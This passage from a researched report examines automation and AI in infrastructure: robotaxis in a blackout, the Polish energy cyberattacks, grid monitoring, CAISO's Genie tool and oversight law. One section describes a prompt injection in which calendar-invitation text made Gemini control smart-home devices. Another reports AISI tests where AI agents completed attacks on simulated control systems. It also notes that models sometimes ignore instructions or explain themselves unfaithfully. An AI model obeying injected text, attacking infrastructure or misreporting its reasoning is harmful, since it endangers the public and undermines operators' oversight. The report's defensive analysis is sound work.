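A 30-second limit on answering calls would have greatly helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call, but a car can stay stuck after the company answers. On the night of the blackout, the city sent companies two messages to avoid the area of the Chinatown fire, and a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew there. An order to leave an area helps only if the cars can follow it without waiting in the same queue for remote help.

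The CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into more of California on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the December blackout as an example of how the cars could block its buses and trolleys. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review and left road safety to the DMV. Its staff had asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and accepted its answer. In September, Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*, proposed new CPUC rules on permits, exemptions and airports, but did not include the emergency planning that San Francisco had asked the commission to take up early.

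State legislators went further with Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. Most of it takes effect in July 2028. It requires companies to have technicians who can attend incidents in person and to notify local governments when a whole system fails, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Conklin (2026), presenting the view of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, notes that companies have had no duty until now to send help to the scene. Companies will also face penalties if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The car that delayed the ambulance would have exceeded that limit, unlike a car that held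 up a fire engine for 20 minutes.

An early version of the bill, as summarised by the California Legislature, would have shortened the queue by requiring at least one remote employee for every three passenger cars. In the example above, that would mean 100 people for 300 cars, enough to answer every request even if every car sent one at every dark signal. This would be expensive because nearly all of those employees would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Published summaries of the final law do not mention the ratio.

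In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The fault differed from the one in the blackout, but it also called for action across the fleet, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake in every city.

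## Attacks on automated infrastructure

Attackers can deliberately cause the same problem at many sites at once, the kind of failure that stopped Waymo's cars. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers disabled equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland and attacked two heat and power plants. Public reports don't mention any customers losing heat or electricity.

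### What the attackers reached in Poland

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added the smaller of the two plants to this account.

| Target | What the attackers did | Effect on supply | What limited the harm |
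|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled the controllers that connect each site to the local grid company | None, but the company could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely | The farms kept generating without the remote connection |
| Large plant heating nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to erase its computers and servers | No reported interruption | Security software blocked the destructive program |
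| Smaller plant heating about 50,000 residents | Stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment, and locked staff out of the controllers | Short outage at the plant, none for customers | Staff restored the controllers from backups |

The attackers damaged the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These substations normally have no staff on site. The attackers also had enough access to disrupt generation. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid at that time.

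Suspicious activity on the large plant's network went back to March 2025. On the day of the attack, the destructive program started on more than 100 computers before security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. A modified version of the program failed later that day.

In July 2026, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claimed that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for customers who get heat from the large plant. Its findings on the wind and solar farms give little support to the idea of a large blackout, and a loss of heating in freezing weather seems the more plausible danger.

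The UK and EU states blamed Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB. CERT Polska had also linked the January findings to a group associated with that unit, but the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

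### From a wind farm to a heat plant

Staff at the smaller plant first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance there. They reported it only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. It took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

The attack on the plant came from a wind farm. The wind farm's only link to the plant was a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on this network could contact any other, and a controller at the plant still had its factory password.

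Keeping control equipment on a separate network is a standard defence, and it gave some protection in Poland. Grid companies there typically accept data from substations only over a simple serial connection, which makes it harder for an intruder at a substation to reach the company's control room. But the grid company's rules did not cover administrative access to the mobile routers, so a breach at the least secure site could expose the rest of the private network.

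CERT Polska found the same configuration at many Polish companies and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends blocking contact between devices that don't need to communicate, and trusting a private network no more than the internet if the plant cannot check how the network is set up.

### When a correct controller receives false measurements

The attackers in Poland damaged equipment, which staff could notice. An attacker who falsifies measurements could do harm while every controller works as designed.

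Suppose a power line has a limit of 80 MW and carries 70 MW. If the controller receives a false reading of 90 MW, it reduces a wind farm's output unnecessarily. If the line carries 90 MW but the reading is 70 MW, the controller does nothing, and a protective relay may later disconnect the line. A safety layer that uses the same reading will not prevent either error.

Physics offers a check. Apart from small losses, the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it:

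```
mismatch = power in − power out − losses
raise an alarm if   |mismatch| > τ
```

Suppose 120 MW enters on one line and 70 MW and 50 MW leave on two others, with negligible losses. If someone changes the 70 MW reading to 90 MW, the mismatch is 120 − 140 = −20 MW.

The threshold τ has to allow for ordinary meter errors. If each of the three meters has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 MW, the typical error of the sum is √3 MW, or about 1.7 MW. A threshold of three times that, 5.2 MW, produces almost one false alarm a day if the software checks every five minutes. With that threshold, the software also usually misses a false reading that is only 4 MW off. Engineers can prepare for such small errors by keeping a margin below the line's limit.

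A check that compares three readings fails completely if an attacker controls all three and keeps them consistent. Detecting the attack then requires a measurement that arrives by another route, such as one from the far end of the line. The check also can't show which reading is false, so the controller needs a safe response that works whichever one it is, such as holding its last setting while a person investigates.

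Software can also learn which combinations of measurements are normal. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used operating data to evaluate AI methods for protecting nuclear control systems. They warn that attackers can manipulate such systems while evading ordinary IT security. A learned detector has the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as the simple check, and it is harder to predict which attacks it will miss.

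### One account that commands many devices

Thousands of small devices rarely fail together, which seems to make them safer than one large power station, but they lose this advantage if one supplier's account can control them all.

An account that controls 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each could switch them all from discharging to charging. The grid would then be short by 1,000 MW, the largest loss that Britain's operator had prepared for in August 2019. Grid operators should count such an account as one large power station when they plan reserves.

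Reusing passwords creates a similar risk even when sites have no common supplier. According to CERT Polska, companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to other sites. CERT Polska could not establish how often this happened because many records were lost when the devices were destroyed.

Dividing the devices among ten accounts with separate passwords would limit the damage from one stolen password to a tenth of them. It would not help if the attacker gained access to the supplier's system for managing all ten accounts, or if the supplier sent every device a faulty software update.

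A limit inside each device is a stronger defence. If remote commands can change a battery's output by at most 1 kW per minute, switching from discharging to charging takes at least ten minutes. The fleet's output then changes by at most 100 MW per minute, slowly enough for a control room to respond. However, a battery limited in this way can't help in the first seconds after a power station fails. Designers can solve this by allowing fast changes only when the battery itself measures an abnormal grid frequency.

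Such a limit is useful only if remote commands can't change it. The attackers in Poland replaced some controllers' software with a corrupted version, which would have erased any limit stored in that software. In two cases they also disabled protective relays.

Simple hardware without a network connection can protect equipment whatever the control software commands. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. The intruder forced valves open, liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A liquid sensor wired directly to the compressors' power supply might have shut them down in time.

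That attack was one of about forty in a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky. Most of the others were ordinary attacks, such as phishing and ransomware, and never reached the machinery. According to Help Net Security, the few that did differed mainly in how well the attackers understood the equipment.

### When an assistant obeys what it reads

A language-model assistant receives both its owner's request and the documents it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in a document the assistant will read, which is usually called prompt injection. An ordinary thermostat is not vulnerable to this attack because its sensor can send it only a temperature.

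In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate smart-home devices, for example by switching on lights and sending a command to open a window. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

The demonstration involved a home, but a building manager might use similar software to read tenants' emails and adjust the heating. Someone outside the company could then influence the heating just by sending an email. Filters for suspicious text can block many such attempts, but they have to detect each new wording.

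Restricting what the assistant can do is safer. It could summarise a tenant's complaint and propose a new setpoint, while a separate program accepts only values between 18 and 24 °C. Even a successful attack could then make the rooms no warmer than 24 °C. For actions that are harder to undo, such as unlocking a door, the assistant could work in approval mode. The approval request should show the exact command, because the assistant's summary may be wrong too.

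### Restoring control by hand

At the smaller Polish plant, recovery depended on people who knew the equipment. The industrial controllers stopped at around 7 am, and staff began to restore them at about 7:30, although the attackers stayed in the network until after 10. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from saved copies, which shortened the outage but erased records that investigators later needed.

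An intruder who is still connected can disable equipment again after staff restore it. Staff can reduce this risk by cutting outside connections first, but they need to know which ones the plant can do without. They also have to suspect an attack, and in this case they thought a contractor had made a mistake.

Manual operation gets harder when many sites fail together. If 30 unstaffed substations each need a two-hour visit, including travel, and the grid company has five crews, the last site gets its remote connection back after 12 hours. Unlike a site that needs constant instructions, the Polish farms could wait to be reconnected because they kept generating.

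Practice helps defenders, but it has been uncommon. The training company SANS Institute says many defenders first encounter industrial control systems during a real incident. SANS sells training on these systems, so it has an interest in describing the gap in experience as large. For the international exercise Locked Shields, it supplied simulated power-plant controls in 2025 and connected them to a simulated transmission system in 2026.

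### What the cyber agencies ask of operators

Less than four weeks before the Polish attack, the American agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance with seven partner bodies, including the FBI and agencies from Germany and Britain. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance has four principles:

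- Understand the particular risks of AI in such systems and train staff to recognise them.
- Assess whether there is a good reason to use AI for the task, and what risks come with the data and suppliers it requires.
- Set up clear governance, and keep testing and monitoring the models.
- Build in safety and security, with human oversight and plans for when the AI fails.

CISA names two dangers. The first is drift, in which a model of the equipment becomes less accurate as the equipment or its use changes. An operator can address this by comparing the model's predictions with new measurements. The second is that AI can bypass a safety process, which an operator can address by keeping the safety layer where the AI has no access to it.

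The guidance is advice, so legal duties have to come from elsewhere. It also cannot replace ordinary security measures. The known weaknesses in Poland, such as default passwords and remote access protected only by a password, did not involve AI.

### How well AI models can attack control systems

AI had at most a small role in the Polish attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of a destructive program used against a manufacturing company on the same day. The attackers apparently chose that method for speed, but it made the program slower.

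Newer models are much better at carrying out attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI models. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

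| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65%.

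The earlier failures showed little about the models' ability to attack industrial equipment, because the models got stuck on the ordinary computer network that comes before the control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports this for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports it for GPT-5.5.

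The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI gave the models access to small networks with no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI expects a larger allowance would improve the results further.

These conditions are closer to the smaller Polish plant, where the attackers explored the network for days before they struck, than to the large one, where security software stopped the destruction. The tests therefore give much more reason to worry about poorly protected sites than about well-defended ones. AISI is developing tests with active defences, which would show how much of the models' success depends on nobody trying to stop them.

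## What human operators keep and what the rules require

Before a crew in the western United States takes a power line or generator out of service for maintenance, someone has to check that the grid can manage without it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, does this for its own grid and much of the wider region. A language-model tool now reads the outage requests first and drafts reports on them, but CAISO's staff still make the decisions. This arrangement, called advisory mode, is the most cautious way to use such software in a control room.

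### Outage requests in California

CAISO handles more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Reviewing a day's outages takes around 40 staff hours. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the Genie tool.

Genie consists of several agents, programs that each use a language model to do one part of a job. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the version that staff were testing in July 2025. One agent read the requests and their free-text notes, picked out important terms and flagged discrepancies. Another searched for similar past outages by equipment, location and procedure, and a third drafted nightly summaries. OATI had first interviewed more than 200 CAISO staff about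 their work over several months. The testers tried each agent separately, because an error is harder to trace once the agents pass results to each other.

Staff can also ask Genie questions, such as which maintenance requests could limit a particular group of lines tomorrow. The software retrieves relevant procedures and past requests and gives them to the language model, which answers with references. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that this reduces invented answers. The answers can still be wrong if the search misses the right document or the model misreads it. The two wrote during the pilot that operators would keep final authority.

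Genie was in daily use by the 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society. Khuhro reports that each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Staff can look up a procedure in seconds instead of minutes. They also have a new map of the spare capacity in each area. Another agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.

These figures show the software is fast. Khuhro gives no error rate or measured total of hours saved. CAISO had chosen review time as its first measure of success, but in July 2025 it was still working out how long a review took without the tool.

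The time saved depends on how much staff recheck. Suppose 7 of 700 daily requests contain a serious problem and the software flags 95% of these problems, missing about one every three days. Staff will probably catch the missed problem if they examine all 700 requests as thoroughly as before, but they will save little time. If they examine only the flagged requests, they will save most of their time but miss the problem too.

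When someone at the IEEE meeting asked how to test for such missed events, the panel recommended comparing the software with established methods, testing it separately for each use and area, and keeping people as a second line of defence. The first two can measure the software's error rate, but people can catch missed events only if they still look at requests that the software has passed.

The panel also reported that CAISO found it easy to get a model 80% of the way to being useful but much harder to get it the rest of the way. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. Out-of-date measurements can also cause wrong answers. The panel advised against letting a model retrain itself on live grid data, because operators need to test a version before they rely on it.

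### Where software has the advantage

Some tasks have to be automated because people can't act fast enough. In the last seconds before the Iberian blackout, nobody could have read an alarm and responded before the next failure. But scheduling a power station or a maintenance outage takes hours or days, so speed is no reason to remove people from those decisions.

Decisions that must be made within about a minute are harder to assign. If an adjustment has to take effect within 60 seconds and an engineer needs 20 seconds to read and confirm it, approval takes a third of the available time. That delay is worthwhile if engineers often catch serious errors, but harmful if they approve almost every proposal. A control room can find out by recording how often engineers reject a proposal and whether they were right to do so.

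The grid's complexity is another argument for automation. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that there are billions of possible scenarios, of which operators evaluate only a handful. For example, a grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

Software can search far more of these combinations than a person can, and TenneT's program for the Dutch grid found better switching plans than those operators often consider. But operators still had to check the plans for problems that the calculation left out. Complexity is therefore a good reason to let software search for plans, but a weaker reason to let it make the final choice. The exception is when there are too many decisions for people to approve, as with the 134 speed limits a minute on Interstate 24.

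Control rooms may also lack experienced staff. Vikas Singhvi of EPRI told the panel that operators have more data and scenarios to deal with, and often have less experience of unfamiliar conditions. Their inexperience is a reason to give them better tools, but it also makes them less likely to notice when a tool is wrong. If a company responds to a shortage by having one person supervise work that five people used to do, that person needs to be better trained than the five were.

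### Where people have the advantage

When something happens that nobody planned for, human operators can telephone a power station, doubt a measurement or send someone to look. A learned model is least reliable in conditions missing from its training data. Paul (2026), in *Why generative AI is good for grids*, makes this point about the neural networks that forecast demand, and notes that extreme weather accounted for 80% of power interruptions in the United States in 2024. These models are therefore least reliable in the rare conditions when customers most need the grid to recover.

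Paul, who works in AI, nevertheless expects newer models to help in a crisis. They could, within minutes, simulate thousands of ways to restore a damaged grid and give operators a choice of plans. He suggests trying this first on microgrids, small local grids that can run on their own. The proposal has no trial results, and even he presents the software as support for experts.

A model trained on past European blackouts would have had no example of a cascade like the one in the Iberian blackout, but the control room operators did not foresee it either. Human judgement is valuable in a new situation only if operators have the information and time to understand it.

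Software also optimises for whatever objective its designers give it, while public infrastructure serves several conflicting aims. In Manchester, engineers rejected signal timings that would have saved drivers time, because the city wanted to favour buses. The example shows that someone has to set the priorities, look for unwanted results and change the priorities when circumstances change, for instance during an evacuation. A person may not have to approve every change the software makes, though, since a designer could have included buses in the objective.

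Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a person in each decision than it first seems, because a utility can be legally responsible for equipment that runs unattended, as it already is for its relays. Making an operator sign off hundreds of recommendations adds little if the operator cannot assess them. It may also hide the decisions that mattered more, such as how many staff to employ or which software to buy. A human check also depends on the procedure around it. In the school case, police arrived even though staff had already correctly cancelled the alert.

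The evidence therefore supports letting software act alone where a person would react too late, provided that simple limits contain its mistakes. The case for human control is strongest for decisions that can be made slowly, are unusual or involve choosing between aims. But these tasks are hard to separate, because people learn to handle unusual situations partly by handling ordinary ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

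The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

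Monitoring an automated system is hard because almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Operators need practice to take over from software, and automation takes most of that practice away. Suppose ten operators on a shift rota deal with 200 disturbances a year. If software then handles 98% of them, four are left, so each operator deals with one every two and a half years on average. Those four are also likely to be the hardest, because the software failed to solve them. Operators who join after the software is installed will lack the years of manual work that its first users can draw on.

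An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators at some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm can't do this. Good automatic control makes the problem worse by hiding a developing fault. For example, if a pump is losing power and the controller compensates by opening a valve further, the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. By then the pump is weak and the operator can't open the valve any further to compensate.

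For automated systems, Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that is too dangerous, and displays that show what the system is doing. She also wrote that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A utility that counts all the hours freed from routine work as savings overlooks the cost of this training.

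### Evidence from operators

In *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) tested part of this argument with an experiment on British railway signalling. Signallers controlled a simulated railway at three levels of automation, during both normal operation and disruption. At the lowest level, they were responsible for the movement of every train. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths, and at the highest, software set the routes from the timetable.

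Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruption. Performance also varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation. These results count against a simple version of Bainbridge's argument, in which automation helps on quiet days but becomes a burden when something goes wrong. The middle level brought much of the benefit and is simpler and probably cheaper to build.

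The experiment could not test the loss of skill, because the signallers already knew how to route trains by hand and a simulator session is far too short for them to forget. Researchers would need a study over several years, with regular tests of manual control, to show whether people who have used automation for most of their careers perform as well. The software also followed a timetable, which made it easier to predict than a neural network.

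Recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and control-room work is quite different from reading a video image. But the result suggests that skills can fade within months.

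The European project AI4REALNET has prepared tests that would address the question more directly, but its report on CORDIS for the year to September 2025 gives no results from operators.

### Conditions for effective supervision

A person watching a screen can still be unable to supervise the system. Effective supervision needs five things, and each was missing in at least one earlier case.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | Where it was missing |
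|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes or seconds to intervene before harm occurs | The last seconds before Spain lost power |
| Information | Measurements that show what the system and equipment are doing | Small Spanish solar installations that the control room could not see |
| Skill | Recent practice in the task | Operators who meet an industrial control system under attack for the first time in a real incident |
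| Authority | Permission to overrule the software, a price order or a schedule | Spanish operators who may have felt bound to start the cheapest plants |
| A safe state | Somewhere for the system to go after the intervention | Driverless taxis that stopped in front of emergency vehicles |

Time is the easiest of these to calculate:

```
time until harm  ≥  time to notice + understand + decide + act
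```

Suppose an overloaded line will trip in 15 minutes. An operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to understand the cause, 4 to choose a remedy and 3 to carry it out, for a total of 13. If software tries to solve the problem first, fails, and calls the operator after 5 minutes, only 10 minutes remain. The operator still needs at least 12, even without having to notice the alarm, and can no longer prevent the trip.

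One remedy is to call the operator when the software starts, so that both work on the problem at once. Another is to set a deadline for the software, in this case 3 minutes, after which it hands over. The handover should include what the software has already changed, so that the operator doesn't lose any of the remaining time finding out.

The number of systems each person oversees also matters. If a problem affects many of them at once, that person has too little time for each, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

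### Why a stop button can be dangerous

Many machines can be made safe by switching them off. If a saw is about to injure someone, anyone nearby can press a button to stop it. Infrastructure often can't be made safe this way, because people depend on it continuously.

Suppose an aggregator's software is discharging 200,000 home batteries at 5 kW each, a total of 1,000 MW, and an operator notices that it is violating some owners' limits. Stopping all the batteries at once would have the same effect on the grid as suddenly losing a large power station. Reducing their output over ten minutes would be safer for the grid, but the violations would last longer.

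People can also mean different things by "stopping": cutting power to the equipment, freezing every setpoint at its last value, or returning control to a simpler program. Freezing works for a few minutes in a building where conditions change slowly, but on a grid it can become dangerous as soon as demand changes. Returning control to a simpler program is usually better, and Google's data centres and the cooling plants run by Luo and colleagues did this.

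A fallback program that nobody has used for years may not be ready to take over, because its settings may be out of date and the equipment may have changed. Switching to it for a few hours each month would reveal such problems on a quiet day and give staff some of the manual practice that Bainbridge recommended.

The right choice can also depend on where the system is. A train with a minor fault can stop on open track, but if there is smoke on board it may be safer to continue to a station than to stop in a tunnel. Designers therefore need to define a safe response for each situation in advance, or the person at the button will have only a few seconds to work it out.

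### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act narrows this considerably with the term "safety component", which means a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that detects dangerous pressure in a gas network would qualify. Software that only chooses the cheapest of several safe power stations might not, depending on whether a wrong choice could cause a power cut. A relay with a fixed threshold is not legally an AI system, because people wrote its rule in full, so the Act does not cover it.

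Article 14 of the Act does not apply directly to trains and cars, because Annex III does not list railways and separate product safety laws govern both kinds of vehicle. An ordinary heating controller in an office building is probably not high-risk, since it neither runs a public heat supply nor performs a safety function. AI that serves as a safety component of a lift can be high-risk under the rules for products.

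A European version of Genie would be a borderline case. A missed conflict between two outages could contribute to a power cut. But the Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment for a person, if they pose no significant risk. Genie's developer would have to document why the exemption applies.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

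- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last point includes a safe state, which a simple stop button does not guarantee. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for intervention, though oversight could hardly count as effective if people always intervened too late.

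Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to a system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to approve each action. An AI traffic system could therefore change signals by itself while staff monitor the results. It is less clear how the article applies to a system that finishes acting before anyone can respond. A developer might argue that people oversee such a system by setting its limits and checking its actions afterward, and regulators or courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

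These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. Systems in service by the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so some older software may remain exempt for years.

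### American standards and inquiries

In the United States, binding rules for grid control rooms apply whether or not the software uses AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the federal energy regulator approves them, grid companies must comply or risk fines. One standard requires certified system operators at the desks where real-time reliability decisions are made. As written, it prevents a company from leaving those desks to software, however good. Other NERC standards cover cybersecurity, and Khuhro says developers of control-room AI treat compliance with them as a design requirement from the start.

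NERC has so far taken a cooperative approach to AI. It is a founding member of SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative to help utilities assess AI before they use it in important grid operations. The more than 25 founding members also include utilities, grid operators, Microsoft and Nvidia. NERC's president, Jim Robb, said in support of the initiative that understanding both the benefits and the risks will be critical as utilities adopt the technology, T&D World reports.

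SAFERai.power plans to produce a risk framework that describes possible failures, levels of autonomy and suitable safeguards. It also plans templates to help developers and utilities document a system's risks, and an open-source toolkit for assessments that are stricter for riskier uses. A shared method could save small utilities from inventing their own. But the group's members include companies that sell AI or want to use it, and no utility has to follow the method unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

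On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days. The inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities, as Walton (2026) notes in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The utilities already use AI to inspect equipment, model outages and serve customers.

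Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called a possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems a new category of risk. The order makes utilities disclose what they use, but it does not limit what the software may do or require a person to supervise it. The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules are needed.

Connecticut may conduct a similar review. Its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for one in October 2026, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each AI system, including who supplies it and how much human oversight it has. Tong said utilities clearly use AI, but the public does not know where or how widely.

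| Measure | Binding? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III infrastructure | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems |
| NERC standards | Yes | Certified operators and cybersecurity, whatever software is in use |
| New York's order | Yes | Reports on AI use twice a year |
| Connecticut petition | No, unless the regulator acts on it | Would require details of each system and its oversight |
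| SAFERai.power | No | Offers a shared method for assessing risk |

### Reconstructing what the software did

A utility can report which AI systems it owns and still be unable to explain a particular decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Such a gap is serious because an investigator who cannot establish what happened cannot tell whether the software, its data or the operator was at fault.

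Suppose a tool like Genie recommends approving a line outage, an operator agrees, and the grid becomes overloaded the next day. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of:

- the measurements, request and documents that the software read, in the versions it had at the time
- the version of the model, its settings and any stored memory
- the recommendation and the results of any safety checks
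- who accepted, changed or rejected it, and when
- the command that reached the equipment and what happened next

The utility needs the record to tell three possible failures apart. If the record shows that the software never received a forecast of high demand, the fault lies in the data connection. If the software received the forecast and still recommended the outage, the model or its instructions need correcting. If it warned of the overload and the operator missed the warning, the utility should look at the display, the workload and the training.

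Asking the model afterwards why it made the recommendation does not solve the problem. *Don't ask AI to explain itself*, an opinion column in Mint, argues that language models give plausible explanations that may not describe the calculation behind the answer. It argues that this is worse when several agents work together, because the outcome then comes from their interaction. References to documents help more because an investigator can check them, but a reference shows only that the document was available and possibly relevant, not that it determined the answer.

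Running the software again later may not produce the same answer. Many language models generate text partly at random, and the developer may have replaced the model in the meantime. Some tools also store what they learn in each session and use it in later ones, including Raphson, an assistant for grid studies presented by EPRI (2026). EPRI lists decision auditing among Raphson's basic design aims, and an engineer must approve the assistant's proposed scope of work before it starts.

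Storing the records should be easy. If each of 700 daily requests needs 200 kilobytes of text and data, the records take up 140 megabytes a day, or about 51 gigabytes a year, which fits on an inexpensive memory card. It is harder to collect records from several suppliers' systems, protect the confidential data in them and make sure the systems' clocks agree. During the Iberian blackout, several steps were only a second apart, so if one clock were two seconds off, the records could show them in the wrong order.

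The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Users of these systems must keep any records they control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. Six months may be too short. Intruders left traces on the network of the large Polish heat plant nine months before they tried to destroy its computers, and the expert panel on the Iberian blackout needed almost eleven months to publish its final report. A utility would normally preserve its records after a known accident, but it can't know to preserve them after a fault that nobody has noticed. It should also keep a copy away from the plant, since the Polish staff erased useful evidence when they reset their controllers.

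The same records can show whether operators are really supervising the software. If they accept 999 of 1,000 recommendations within three seconds each, the software may be excellent or the operators may have stopped reading. A utility could find out which by adding 50 test recommendations with known errors over a year, without letting them reach the equipment, and counting how many its staff catch.
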